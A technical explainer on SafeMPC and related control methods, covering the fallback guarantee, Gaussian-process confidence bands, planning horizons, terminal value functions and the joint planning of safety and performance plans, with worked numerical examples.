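If the controller finds no new plan at the next step, it keeps what remains of the old one and adds the backup controller at the end. The following table shows this fallback rule for T = 3:

| Time | Search for a plan | Plan the controller holds | Input it applies |
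|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | succeeds | u₀, u₁, u₂ | u₀ |
| 1 | fails | u₁, u₂, backup | u₁ |
| 2 | fails | u₂, backup, backup | u₂ |
| 3 | fails | backup, backup, backup | backup |
| 4 | succeeds | v₀, v₁, v₂ | v₀ |

By time 3 the system has reached the safe set, where the backup controller can take over for as long as necessary. The inputs left over from an old plan are feedback rules, so they still respond to the system's actual state.

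Koller and colleagues prove by induction that this procedure is safe if the GP's band contains g wherever the controller relies on it, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ.

The system starts in the safe set. If the controller finds no plan at the first step, it runs the backup controller, which is safe by assumption. If it finds a plan, the true states will lie inside the predicted sets, so the system will obey its constraints for T steps and end in the safe set.

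Suppose the controller has a safe plan at some later time and applies its first input. If it finds a new plan at the next step, that plan is safe for the same reason as before. If it doesn't, the rest of the old plan still leads to the safe set, where the backup controller takes over. The controller has a safe plan in both cases, so the same argument applies at every later step.

In this argument, every step relies on the same event, so no probabilities multiply. The controller also doesn't need to recheck an old plan when new data change the GP. If the band contained g when the controller made the plan, the true states will stay in the sets computed then, whatever the updated model predicts.

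### Why SafeMPC does without recursive feasibility

Control engineers usually prove that an MPC controller can run forever by showing *recursive feasibility*, which means that if the planning problem has a solution now, it will have one at the next step. In the standard proof, they drop the first input of the old plan, add an input at the end, and show that the result solves the new problem.

Koller and colleagues say that they cannot prove this for SafeMPC without further assumptions. The new plan has to end in the safe set one step later than the old plan did, and there may be no last input that achieves this. The backup controller, the obvious candidate, may fail the terminal constraint because in the 2019 version it may let the system leave the safe set while still obeying the state constraints. Even a backup controller that keeps the real system in the safe set may fail, because the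 predicted set is larger than the real one and may extend beyond the safe set. New data also change the GP's mean, so the part of the plan that passed the earlier check may not pass again.

The growth of the sets makes SafeMPC a harder case than some other controllers. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, study linear systems with disturbances of limited size. A fixed feedback gain keeps the error inside a region that they can compute beforehand and that is the same at every step. Their basic method also uses a terminal set that the system may leave, so it too lacks recursive feasibility and falls back on the last valid plan. They can prove recursive feasibility and drop the fallback if they instead require that some controller keep the error-free model inside the terminal set. SafeMPC has no fixed error region, because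 the size of its sets depends on where the plan goes and what data the agent has.

Later methods face the same choice. *Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control* (2021) points out that a terminal set the system may leave is easier to design but requires a switching mechanism. To obtain recursive feasibility, it assumes that some input takes every state in the last predicted set into the terminal set. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025) proves recursive feasibility for a GP model, but assumes a terminal input that keeps every state in the terminal set within that set, with a margin, under every sampled version of the dynamics.

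The fallback guarantees that the controller always has a safe input, even when the planning problem has no solution. This guarantee is weaker than recursive feasibility, but it is enough for safety. *Safe Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2022) draws the same distinction and proves recursive feasibility for its algorithm as a whole. Its main planner needs no terminal constraint, because the algorithm uses the planner's input only if a backup planner will have a solution at the next step.

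The fallback also helps when the solver fails. SafeMPC's planning problem is non-convex, so the solver may miss a plan that exists or run out of time. In either case, the controller can continue with the old plan. Recursive feasibility alone would not help here, because it only ensures that a solution exists, not that the solver will find it.

The fallback does not ensure progress. The theorem does not limit how long the controller can go without a new plan, so a race car could satisfy every constraint and still spend most of the race returning to the middle of the track.

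### What the guarantee rests on

The theorem has five main premises: the GP's uncertainty is calibrated, the smoothness constants are correct, the safe set and backup controller work as described, the dynamics are deterministic, and the controller observes the true state. The risk δ covers very little of the chance that one of these premises is false. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains that the probability in bounds of this kind refers to randomness in the data, while the unknown function is fixed. A 95% guarantee therefore does not include the chance that an engineer has chosen the wrong smoothness constant.

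Such a mistake can make an unsafe plan look safe. In the one-dimensional example without feedback, the controller used L_g = 0.1 and predicted a radius of 0.108 after four steps, within the safe set's half-width of 0.12. If the true value of L_g were 0.3, the state could end up 0.143 from the centre, outside the safe set. The RKHS assumption ensures that some valid L_g exists but does not give its value. The agent cannot simply estimate it by experiment, because each experiment has to be safe.

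Every plan ends in the safe set, so if that set contains states from which the backup controller fails, the terminal constraint does not guarantee safety. The backup controller must also respect the input limits. Koller and colleagues stated this condition in 2018 but left it out of their relaxed assumption in 2019, although their definition of safety still requires it.

A safety guarantee without an end date depends on deterministic dynamics. If an independent Gaussian gust of wind hit the car at every step, each gust would have some chance of pushing it off the road, and a car that drove forever would eventually be pushed off. Koller and colleagues chose a deterministic system because it is difficult to design a safe set and a backup controller for a stochastic one.

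Finally, the plan has to start from the true state. If it starts instead from a small ellipsoid around a noisy measurement, the designer must either assume that the ellipsoid always contains the true state or bound the probability that it does, jointly over all time steps. The larger first set also shortens the plan. In the one-dimensional example, an initial radius of 0.02 would cut it from four steps to three.

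### Fixing β at 2

The SafeMPC experiments replace the theoretical β with 2, a value Koller and colleagues took from *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017). Berkenkamp and colleagues chose it so that the agent could learn from less data, and they acknowledge that the resulting guarantee holds "per-state, rather than jointly over the state space".

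This brings back the problem of per-step probabilities in a milder form. A GP's errors at neighbouring inputs are strongly correlated, so a controller that stays near familiar inputs does not take a new independent risk at every step. But a constant β also leaves out the growth that the theory requires as data accumulate. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) describes constant values as common in control but ad hoc, with no clear way to derive them from the properties of a real system.

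In one experiment, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* tested how much this matters by generating 100 random functions with a known norm and fitting GPs to 10,000 noisy data sets for each. With β = 2, the band failed to contain the whole function for an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets for each function. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the failure rate depended heavily on the function. Someone who had tested β = 2 on a few easy functions could have concluded that it was safe.

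A further experiment used SafeOpt, an algorithm that looks for the maximum of an unknown function and must never try an input whose value falls below a safety threshold:

| How the experiment set β | Unsafe runs out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| From theory, with the true norm | 0 |
| From theory, with a norm that was too small | 1,338 |

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* used a risk of 1% for the two theoretical settings, so about 100 unsafe runs would have been acceptable. These rates do not transfer directly to SafeMPC, which tests different functions and adds considerable slack when it encloses its errors in ellipsoids. That slack may well hide a β that is too small. If so, a method with tighter sets would need a more carefully chosen β.

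The theoretical value is sometimes small enough to be practical. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), newer bounds that can be computed from the data give bands only slightly wider than the usual rules of thumb. Bounding the norm is harder. The 2024 paper finds no current way to derive a numerical limit on it from realistic knowledge of a system, and deliberately choosing a very large limit can stop the algorithm from exploring at all. The paper proposes basing safety on a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the noise instead, because engineers can more easily judge how fast a quantity might change.

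## Why does a learning agent need to plan far ahead?

A plan of H steps ignores every cost after its last step. If no step can cost more than c_max, the ignored part of the discounted sum is at most

γᴴ·c_max/(1 − γ)

The discounted sum can't exceed c_max/(1 − γ), and up to a fraction γᴴ of that maximum may lie beyond the end of an H-step plan. This limit is called the *truncation bound*. With γ = 0.99, the fraction is 86% at H = 15 and 5% at H = 300.

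The planning length an agent needs depends mostly on γ. Cutting the fraction to 5% takes 29 steps at γ = 0.9, about 300 at γ = 0.99 and about 3,000 at γ = 0.999. Improving accuracy adds comparatively few steps. At γ = 0.99, another 69 steps halve the fraction, whatever its size. *Dual dynamic programming for stochastic programs over an infinite horizon* (2023) derives a planning length that follows the same pattern, growing roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ) but only with the logarithm of the accuracy required.

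### A planner that never repairs the pump

Suppose a faulty pump wastes 2 units of energy every hour, and a repair costs 20 units once and ends the waste for good. With γ = 0.99 per hour, never repairing the pump costs 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200 units, ten times as much as repairing it now. A planner that looks only H hours ahead compares smaller numbers:

| Hours planned | Leave the pump alone | Repair it now | Choice |
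|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.8 | 20 | leave |
| 10 | 19.1 | 20 | leave |
| 11 | 20.9 | 20 | repair |
| 15 | 28.0 | 20 | repair |
| no limit | 200 | 20 | repair |

Replanning every hour doesn't correct the mistake. With H = 10, the planner compares 19.1 with 20 each time, leaves the pump alone, and eventually incurs the full 200.

With H = 11 the planner chooses correctly, even though 90% of the largest possible total falls after the plan ends. The truncation bound limits how large the ignored costs can be, but the planner only needs to rank its options correctly. *How long is long enough?* (2024), which studies energy storage scheduling, calls a planning horizon a *forecast horizon* if its near-term decisions are also optimal for the endless problem, whatever prices follow. For the pump, the shortest forecast horizon is 11 hours.

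Short plans also often fail on robot tasks when the target is far away, even if the model is perfect. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested a planner on 16 simulated manipulation tasks. The planner tried five-step action sequences in the simulator itself, so its predictions were exact, and chose the sequence that came closest to the target. It succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away and 41% when it was twenty steps away.

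The main problem with planning only five steps ahead was probably that good and poor action sequences ended up about equally far from a distant target, so the planner could hardly tell them apart. A five-step plan may also count a necessary detour, such as moving a gripper into position before grasping, as lost progress. This was probably a smaller problem, because Alrasheed and colleagues found that the distance to the target fell almost steadily during expert demonstrations. In a further test with a learned model, extending the plan as far as the goal raised success from 30% to 47%.

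### Why a longer plan can be worse

A learned model feeds its own predictions back in as inputs, so an error at one step affects all the later ones. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) bounds the effect on predicted reward. Let ε be the largest error in the model's probabilities for the next state, added up over all states. After n steps, the error in the predicted probabilities is at most nε. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the total error over H steps is at most

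ε·H(H − 1)/2

This is 105ε for 15 steps and 435ε for 30, so doubling the plan roughly quadruples the error.

The bound measures how much probability the model puts on the wrong states, but not how far those states are from the correct ones. This makes the bound useless for a deterministic system such as SafeMPC's. If a model's prediction of the car's position is off by one centimetre, the model has put all its probability on the wrong state, even though the error may hardly affect the cost.

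One way to reduce compounding errors is to predict several steps ahead directly. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) uses a separate predictor for each number of steps. This removes from the error bound a factor that grows with the remaining length of the plan. The method helps only if the error of a direct prediction grows slowly with the number of steps it covers.

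### The planning discount and model accuracy

Long plans can also make an agent overfit its data. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied an agent that estimates a model from data and then plans as if the model were correct. Its task has a true discount factor γ, but it may plan with a smaller one, the *planning discount* γₚ. Lowering γₚ is like shortening the plan to about 1/(1 − γₚ) steps.

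For a system with finitely many states and actions, and a known reward between 0 and R_max, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the agent loses at most

(γ − γₚ)·R_max / ((1 − γ)(1 − γₚ)) + (2R_max/(1 − γₚ)²)·√(ln(2·S·A·|Π|/δ)/(2n))

compared with the best policy. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and n is the number of times the agent has observed each action in each state. |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at this planning discount under some set of transition probabilities.

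The first term is the loss from undervaluing the future, which falls to zero as γₚ rises to γ. The second is the loss from relying on a model built from limited data, which rises with γₚ.

|Π| also rises with γₚ. At γₚ = 0, only one policy can be optimal (barring ties), because the agent simply takes the largest immediate reward in every state. As γₚ approaches one, nearly every policy can be optimal under some transition probabilities. A far-sighted agent therefore chooses from a larger set of policies and is more likely to pick one that looks good only because of chance patterns in the data.

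As an illustration, take 10 states, two actions, R_max = 1, γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05 and n = 100,000, and count all 1,024 possible policies in |Π|:

| Planning discount γₚ | Approximate steps | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 90.0 | 1.7 | 91.7 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 80.0 | 6.6 | 86.6 |
| 0.97 | 33 | 66.7 | 18.3 | 85.0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0 | 165.0 | 165.0 |

The best planning discount in the table is 0.97. However, no policy can lose more than 100 here, so the bound guarantees very little even with 100,000 observations of every action in every state. The bound shows why an intermediate planning discount might be best, but the evidence that one often is comes from experiments.

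Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random systems, each with 10 states, two actions and a true discount of γ = 0.99. For each system they drew 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 trajectories of ten steps. The best planning discount rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed below 0.65. That corresponds to a horizon of fewer than three steps, compared with 100 steps for the true discount.

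Short plans probably suit these systems because each action leads to one of only five states, chosen at random from the ten, so the first action makes little difference after a few steps. Jiang, Singh and Tewari found in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* that, with an accurate model, the loss from a short plan depends on the structure of both the rewards and the dynamics. A short plan should cause a greater loss for a car whose speed out of a bend affects the whole of the next straight than for a system in which the effects of an action soon fade.

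The 2015 paper also tested a search algorithm called UCT, which samples possible futures from a simulator. With 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 samples per decision, an intermediate search depth earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number of samples. Because the simulator was accurate, the harm from searching too deep came from having too few samples to judge long sequences.

Designers can choose the planning discount by cross-validation, planning with a model built from part of the data and scoring the result on a model built from the rest. In the random systems, this came close to the best fixed discount at every data size, although Jiang and colleagues warn that small validation sets bias the scores.

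### How far ahead recent methods look

Many controllers that plan with neural networks look only a few steps ahead. *VIGOR* (2026) describes three steps as standard practice for controllers that plan in a learned representation of the state. When it compared 3, 5 and 10 steps on two robot tasks, the controllers that planned further ahead learned more slowly but reached similar final rewards.

*HaM-World* (2026) found a clearer limit on how far ahead it helps to plan, with the best horizon between 6 and 14 steps on all four test tasks. At 20 steps, reward on three tasks was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the method's usual six steps, and planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long. On the fourth task, balancing a pole on a cart, reward was still higher at 20 steps than at six.

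Other methods use the model to generate training data. The agent runs the model forward from states it has actually visited and trains a policy on these imagined trajectories, or *rollouts*. Here H is the length of a rollout, and no controller has to search through action sequences while the system is running. The same errors still accumulate, and a policy trained on inaccurate rollouts can learn behavior that works poorly in the real system.

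*On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) presents Infoprop, a method intended to make long rollouts usable. It uses an ensemble, a group of neural networks whose disagreement indicates epistemic uncertainty. The usual method draws one network at random at every step, which adds the disagreement to the rollout as if it were noise in the real system. Infoprop estimates how much of the spread in predictions comes from disagreement and reduces the effect of that disagreement on the rollout. It also stops a rollout when the estimated loss of information exceeds a limit, either at one step or in total.

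The Infoprop experiments used simulated robots, with five training runs each. On a one-legged hopper, Infoprop's rollouts of up to 100 steps stayed close to the real data. Rollouts from MBPO, an earlier method, spread widely after 11 steps, and MACURA, which adapts its rollout length to the model's uncertainty, stops after at most 10. Across the main tasks, the agent with Infoprop matched or beat MACURA and did much better than MBPO. Its rollouts were also much longer on average, except on the four-legged ant robot.

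Accurate rollouts did not always make training stable. On a simulated humanoid, the agent became unstable late in training even though its rollouts still matched the real data. On the hopper, a stricter filter made rollouts more accurate but learning less stable. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that the part of the agent that estimates future reward overfitted. Adding layer normalisation, a standard stabilising technique, made learning on the hopper stable again.

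In other studies too, the effect of a longer horizon depended on the model and the task. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared horizons from 1 to 31 steps. Reward clearly fell as the horizon grew for models that predict one step at a time, but not for a model that predicts a whole sequence at once. Even with that kind of model, training on sequences of 32 steps gave little gain over training on 8. *WIMLE* (2026) used one or two steps for easy tasks and eight for hard ones, and stayed stable at up to 40 steps on a humanoid hurdles task. In a robot-learning test, *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) found that longer rollouts gave better policies across the range it tested, possibly because more of them ended in success.

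### Replacing part of the plan with a learned value

An agent can also estimate the costs beyond the end of its plan. A *terminal value function* V̂ takes the last predicted state and returns an estimate of the total discounted cost from there on. The planner then minimises

c(x₀, u₀) + γ·c(x₁, u₁) + … + γᴴ⁻¹·c(x_{H−1}, u_{H−1}) + γᴴ·V̂(x_H)

With an accurate V̂, even an agent that plans only one step ahead repairs the pump. A broken pump has a true value of 20, the cost of repairing it, and a repaired one has a value of 0. Waiting an hour therefore costs 2 + 0.99 × 20 = 21.8, compared with 20 for an immediate repair.

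The longer the plan, the less accurate V̂ has to be. If V̂ underestimates the value of a broken pump but is right about a repaired one, the planner still chooses the repair as long as the error is smaller than this:

| Hours planned | Largest error in V̂ before the planner leaves the pump |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 19.0 |

Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, bound the loss when both the model and the value function contain errors. For an agent that maximises reward, the loss compared with the best policy is at most

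(2/(1 − γᴴ))·(C + ε_p/2 + γᴴ·ε_v)

Here ε_v is the largest error in V̂, and ε_p is how far the optimiser falls short of the best plan. C is the effect of model error:

C = ε_m·(R_max·(γ + 2γ² + … + (H − 1)γᴴ⁻¹) + γᴴ·H·V_max)

where ε_m is the largest model error in one step and V_max is the largest value V̂ can take. The first part of C covers wrong rewards during the plan. The second covers the error from applying V̂ to the wrong final state. Setting V̂ to zero gives a plan with no terminal value. Then ε_v can be as large as R_max/(1 − γ), and γᴴ·ε_v becomes the truncation bound.

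An agent that looks one step ahead with an exact model loses at most 2γε_v/(1 − γ), or 198ε_v at γ = 0.99. With H = 15, the value error contributes only 12.3ε_v to the new bound. However, the proof assumes that the agent carries out all 15 steps before planning again, and so uses V̂ only once every 15 steps. An MPC controller replans at every step. Applying the one-step result to it, again with an exact model, gives a bound of 2γᴴε_v/(1 − γ), or 172ε_v, which is only 13% lower than the bound for looking one step ahead.

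The bound is also less informative about model error than it looks. If V_max is R_max/(1 − γ), the largest total reward possible, the part due to model error simplifies to

2γ·R_max·ε_m/(1 − γ)²

which does not depend on H. The bound therefore shows what an agent risks by planning with a learned model at all, but in this case it does not show that a longer plan suffers more from model error. A longer plan can still do worse under the bound if it is harder to optimise, since that raises ε_p.

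Sikchi and colleagues trained a simulated model car to drive around a circle with a radius of one metre at a set speed. Their method, LOOP, which uses a terminal value, learned to drift around the circle. Planners without a terminal value failed to learn this because the benefit of drifting comes only after their plans end.

A value function is also learned from data, so it is least reliable in states the agent has rarely seen, and a short rollout may end in one of these states. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) therefore argues for longer rollouts, since the factor γᴴ shrinks the error in the final value as the rollout length H grows. It stops a rollout when the model's predictions become too uncertain. At γ = 0.99, however, 15 steps remove only 14% of that error, so rollouts have to be long to reduce it much.

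### Why the performance plan can use an approximate model

A performance plan can contain large errors and still be useful, because the agent only needs to rank its possible actions. Alrasheed and colleagues trained a model on sequences of five steps and then used it to predict thirty. Errors built up, but the model still reliably ranked an expert's actions above altered versions of them.

A more accurate model doesn't always plan better. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a model on a navigation task and found that the one with the smallest one-step error was the worst long-range planner. This was a single task, and the versions also differed in how much past information they used, so the result does not show that accuracy itself was harmful.

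In SafeMPC, the safety plan is separate from the performance plan, so errors in the performance plan only reduce reward. A car that loses time in a bend can try another line on the next lap, but an error in the safety plan may take the car off the track before the controller can correct the error.

The safe version of LOOP maximises the average reward predicted by an ensemble of models, but requires the total constraint cost to stay below a limit even under the model that predicts the highest cost. In the drifting experiment, it had the fewest constraint violations during training. Some still occurred because the limit applies to the total cost over the plan, and all the models can be wrong at once.

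## How can one controller plan over both horizons at once?

At every time step, SafeMPC solves a single optimisation problem for two plans. The safety plan has T inputs, u₀ to u_{T−1}, and must satisfy every safety constraint. The performance plan has H inputs, v₀ to v_{H−1}, and should have the lowest expected cost under an approximate model. Both plans start from the current state, and their first r inputs must be the same. Koller and colleagues set out the problem as follows:

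minimise the expected value of c(X₀, v₀) + γ·c(X₁, v₁) + … + γᴴ⁻¹·c(X_{H−1}, v_{H−1})

subject to three requirements:

- The safety plan keeps every predicted set within the state constraints, keeps its inputs within their limits, and ends in the safe set.
- Each X_{t+1} follows from X_t and v_t under the performance model.
- u_t = v_t for t = 0, …, r − 1.

X_t is a random variable because the controller cannot predict exactly where the system will be after t steps. The number r is at least 1 and at most the smaller of T and H.

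The safety constraints apply only to the u inputs and the cost depends only on the v inputs, so the shared inputs are the only link between the plans. With r = 1, the controller in effect chooses, from all the first inputs that could begin a safe plan, the one that allows the lowest expected cost.

*Autonomous UAV Navigation in an Unknown Environment via Multi-Trajectory Model Predictive Control* (Saccani and Fagiano, 2026) uses the same structure for a drone flying among unknown obstacles. The safe plan must bring the drone to a stop inside the area its laser scanner has found to be free, while the other plan heads for the target. *Provably Safe Decentralized Contingency MPC under State-Only Information and Limited Sensing* (2026) also combines two separate horizons with a shared first input.

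### One control cycle

With T = 4, H = 15 and r = 1, a cycle goes like this:

1. The controller measures the state and starts both plans there.
2. A solver proposes values for all the inputs.
3. The solver computes four ellipsoids for the safety plan and a sequence of Gaussian distributions for the performance plan.
4. It checks the safety constraints, computes the expected cost and adjusts the inputs. It repeats this until it finds no further improvement or gives up.
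5. If the solver has found a solution, the controller stores the new safety plan in place of the old one, applies u₀, and discards the rest of the performance plan.
6. If the solver has found no solution, the controller follows the fallback rule and applies the next input of the stored safety plan.
7. The controller records how the system moved, as new data for the GP, and the next cycle begins.

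The controller does not use the performance plan in step 6. The plan's remaining inputs may have looked good one step earlier, but the controller never checked them for safety.

### Why a bad performance model cannot make the system unsafe

Suppose a car's performance model swaps left and right. The controller would rank its steering moves badly, and the car might spend the whole lap on the slow side of the track. But any move it chose would still be the first input of a safety plan that had passed every check. The performance model only affects which of these inputs the controller chooses, so the fallback proof applies unchanged.

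The solution doesn't have to be optimal either. If the solver stops early with a poor performance plan but a valid safety plan, the system loses some reward but remains safe. If an unusual performance model makes the problem so hard that the solver finds no solution, the controller uses the stored plan.

*Anytime Plug-and-Play Control with Contract-Based Distributed MPC* (2026) uses this separation to control several agents that must not collide. Each agent's performance plan tracks a fast reference path without accounting for the other agents. Only the safe plan includes the collision constraints.

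In SafeMPC, however, the two plans are not fully independent, because both use the same GP. The guarantee holds despite any error that the performance model adds to the GP's predictions, but if the GP's confidence band fails to contain g, the safety plan may be wrong too.

### The performance models in SafeMPC

Koller and colleagues used a very simple performance model in 2018. It describes the state after each step as a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s. For one state variable, the next step is

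m₊ = h(m, u) + μ(m, u)
s₊ = σ(m, u)

(The paper leaves h out of the first formula, although its GP models only the error g.) The new standard deviation depends on the old mean but not on the old standard deviation. The model therefore treats each step as if the system were certain to be at the previous mean, and the uncertainty does not accumulate.

In 2019 they replaced this with a Taylor approximation of both the mean and the variance, which carries the old uncertainty forward. In the simplest version of this idea, if the predicted next state has slope a with respect to the current one, the standard deviation follows

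s₊² = a²s² + σ²

The following table applies both models to the earlier illustrative system, with slope 1.1, σ = 0.01, β = 2 and no feedback. It assumes the GP's mean is flat. The columns for the performance models give two standard deviations, and the last column gives the radius of the safety set.

| Step | 2018 model | Simple Taylor model | Safety set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
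| 2 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.044 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.038 | 0.073 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.055 | 0.151 |
| 15 | 0.020 | 0.177 | 2.403 |

After 15 steps, the safety set is far too wide to be useful for estimating cost, while the Taylor model's prediction is still fairly narrow. It may be too narrow, because the formula treats the errors of successive steps as independent, but here that only makes the cost estimate less accurate.

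The spread also influences how the agent explores. In the cart-and-pole task, Koller and colleagues used a *saturating cost*, which for one variable is

c(x) = 1 − exp(−W(x − x_g)²/2)

where x_g is the target and W sets how quickly the cost rises with distance. Close to the target it behaves like a squared distance, and far away it levels off at 1. If x is Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s, the expected cost has an exact formula:

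1 − exp(−W(m − x_g)²/(2(1 + Ws²))) / √(1 + Ws²)

When W = 1, raising s from 0 to 1 lowers the expected cost from 0.989 to 0.925 if the mean is 3 units from the target, because an uncertain state has some chance of being near the target. The same increase raises the expected cost from 0 to 0.293 if the mean is exactly on target. The agent therefore prefers uncertain states while it is far from the target and avoids them once it reaches the target.

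### Correcting an action after planning

A simpler way to combine the two plans is to make them one after the other. The controller first finds the best performance plan, ignoring the constraints, and then looks for the safe plan with the closest inputs. This is roughly how a predictive safety filter works, and it suits any agent that proposes actions, however the agent chooses them.

Koller and colleagues show what can go wrong in their Example 10. An agent starts at 0 on the integer line, can move by −1, 0 or +1 at each step, and has a perfect model. The cost is −2 at position −1, −1 at position +1, and 0 everywhere else. Only the nonnegative positions are safe, and all of them belong to the safe set.

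Without constraints, the best plan is to move to −1 and stay there, so the agent proposes −1. The filter replaces this with the closest safe option, which is 0 (a difference of 1) rather than +1 (a difference of 2). The agent is still at 0, so the same proposal and correction repeat forever, and it never receives any benefit. At γ = 0.9, moving to +1 and staying there would have had a total cost of −9.

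Joint planning compares the two safe moves by their cost. Suppose H = 2, so that the plan counts the cost of the present position and the next one. Staying at 0 has a predicted cost of 0, and moving to +1 has a predicted cost of −0.9, so the controller moves to +1. At the next step it stays there for the same reason. (Koller and colleagues say that the example applies to any horizon of at least one step. With their cost formula, though, H = 1 counts only the present position, so the agent has nothing to choose between.)

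The example shows that the distance between two actions can be a poor measure of how much their results differ. *FAITH* (2026), another paper on safety filters, notes that minimising the change to an action does not optimise the task's return. Koller and colleagues suspect that separating the agent from the safety mechanism could also cause oscillation, with the agent constantly pushing towards a constraint.

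### What the example does not show about filters

The agent in Example 10 gets stuck because it never takes the filter into account. An agent that learned from the results of its corrected actions could find out that proposing −1 leaves it at 0, while proposing +1 earns something. It would then propose +1, and the filter would have nothing to correct.

Pfrommer, Gautam and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control*, similarly use an MPC safety guide to correct an agent's unsafe actions, and a penalty during training so that the agent's own policy learns to behave safely. For linear systems, they show that this penalty allows an optimal policy that is provably safe without the guide. They tested the method on a simulated quadrotor with linearised dynamics.

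A filter can also use information about the task. *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters* (2026) weights a change to an action by how much it would affect the long-term return. If the return is a quadratic function of the action, the filter finds the best safe action exactly. Weighting helps when an action has several components, such as steering and braking, and changing one reduces the return more than changing another. It would not help in Example 10, because the agent has only one input, and 0 is closer to −1 than +1 is under any positive weight. The return there is also far from quadratic, since the good positions lie on either side of a worthless one.

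In Example 10, even the smallest possible correction is also very large. A car's steering can change by a fraction of a degree, and if the cost varies smoothly with the steering angle, a small correction usually raises it only slightly. Staying close to the proposed action may even work better than what other filters do. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) considers a filter that switches to the safest available action whenever the agent proposes an unsafe one. This ignores the task completely and makes the robot jitter, so the paper's method looks for a safe action near the proposed one instead.

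### When the two plans disagree

Joint planning has a related weakness. With r = 1, only the first input of the performance plan has to belong to a safe plan. In Koller and colleagues' formulation, the state constraints do not apply to the performance plan. A race car's performance plan could therefore cut across the grass inside a bend, as long as its first tenth of a second was safe.

In Example 10, this can bring back the very problem that joint planning was supposed to solve. If the agent stays at 0 for the first step, its performance plan may still go to −1 at the second. With a long enough horizon, the predicted benefit of doing so exceeds the benefit of moving to +1. At γ = 0.9 and T = H, the best predicted costs are:

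| H | r | Staying at 0 first | Moving to +1 first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −0.90 | move to +1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1.62 | −1.71 | move to +1 |
| 4 | 1 | −3.08 | −2.44 | stay at 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −1.54 | −2.44 | move to +1 |

With H = 4 and r = 1, the controller stays at 0 because it plans to move to −1 one step later. At the next step, the safety plan again rules out −1 and the controller postpones the move again, so it never achieves the predicted cost of −3.08. The same happens for every horizon of four or more steps if γ is above about 0.62. Under those conditions, even an agent that started at +1 would go back to 0 to be nearer to −1, which it can never enter.

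Sharing two inputs solves the problem here. The positions after the first and second steps must both be safe, so the agent can no longer plan to reach −1 at the second step. It may still plan to reach −1 at the third step, but it can collect the benefit of +1 on the way. Moving to +1 is the better first step for any horizon of at least two steps.

With a larger r, the controller can still choose from the same first inputs, because the performance plan has no safety constraints of its own and can always copy the first r inputs of any safe plan. However, the lowest cost that the controller predicts for each first input can rise, and cannot fall, because every additional shared input removes some of the performance plan's options.

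### The cost of sharing too many inputs

At the largest possible value, r = T (if H is at least T), the performance plan has to follow the safety plan all the way into the safe set. This can be just as misleading, because the controller replans at every step and can keep postponing the return as long as a safe way back exists, so the real system may never need to return.

In another small example of the effect, an agent can occupy positions 0 to 3 and move by one position per step. Only position 0 is in the safe set. Position 3 has a cost of −1, and each move has a cost of 0.01. γ is 0.9, T is 4 and H is 8.

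With r = 1, the agent moves from 0 to 3 in three steps and stays there. At position 3 it can always wait one step and still get back to 0 in the remaining three, so it has a valid safety plan at every step.

With r = 4, the performance plan must be back at position 0 after four steps. No plan can go from 0 to position 3 and back in that time, so the earliest predicted visit is at the seventh step. Going out and back first would add penalties for the extra moves without making that visit any earlier, so the best plan is to wait for four steps and then go to position 3. The controller waits one step and then makes the same plan again, so it never leaves position 0.

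So r = 2 corrects the mistake in Example 10, but r = 4 causes one in a task that r = 1 handles perfectly. A reasonable alternative that would work in both examples is to keep r = 1 and put the known state constraints into the performance plan, at least for its mean path. A penalty would be safer than a hard constraint, because with a hard constraint an inaccurate performance model could leave the problem without a solution even though a safe plan existed.

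Koller and colleagues also used a softer link in their exploration experiments. They set r = 1 and penalised the squared distance between the performance plan's mean and the centre of the safety plan's ellipsoid at each step. The plans could still separate, but only where the performance plan gained enough information to outweigh the penalty. The designer has to choose the penalty's weight, which determines how closely the plans agree.

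When r is above 1, the performance model must also handle feedback, because every shared input after the first is a feedback rule. The Taylor model of 2019 can include linear feedback rules, so it does not prevent a larger r.

### When disagreement is useful

Saccani and Fagiano allow the drone's performance plan to leave the area known to be free of obstacles. This area usually expands as the drone moves and scans behind more obstacles, so a plan that breaks the present constraints may become possible a few steps later. A drone that kept its whole plan inside the area would tend to approach the edge more slowly.

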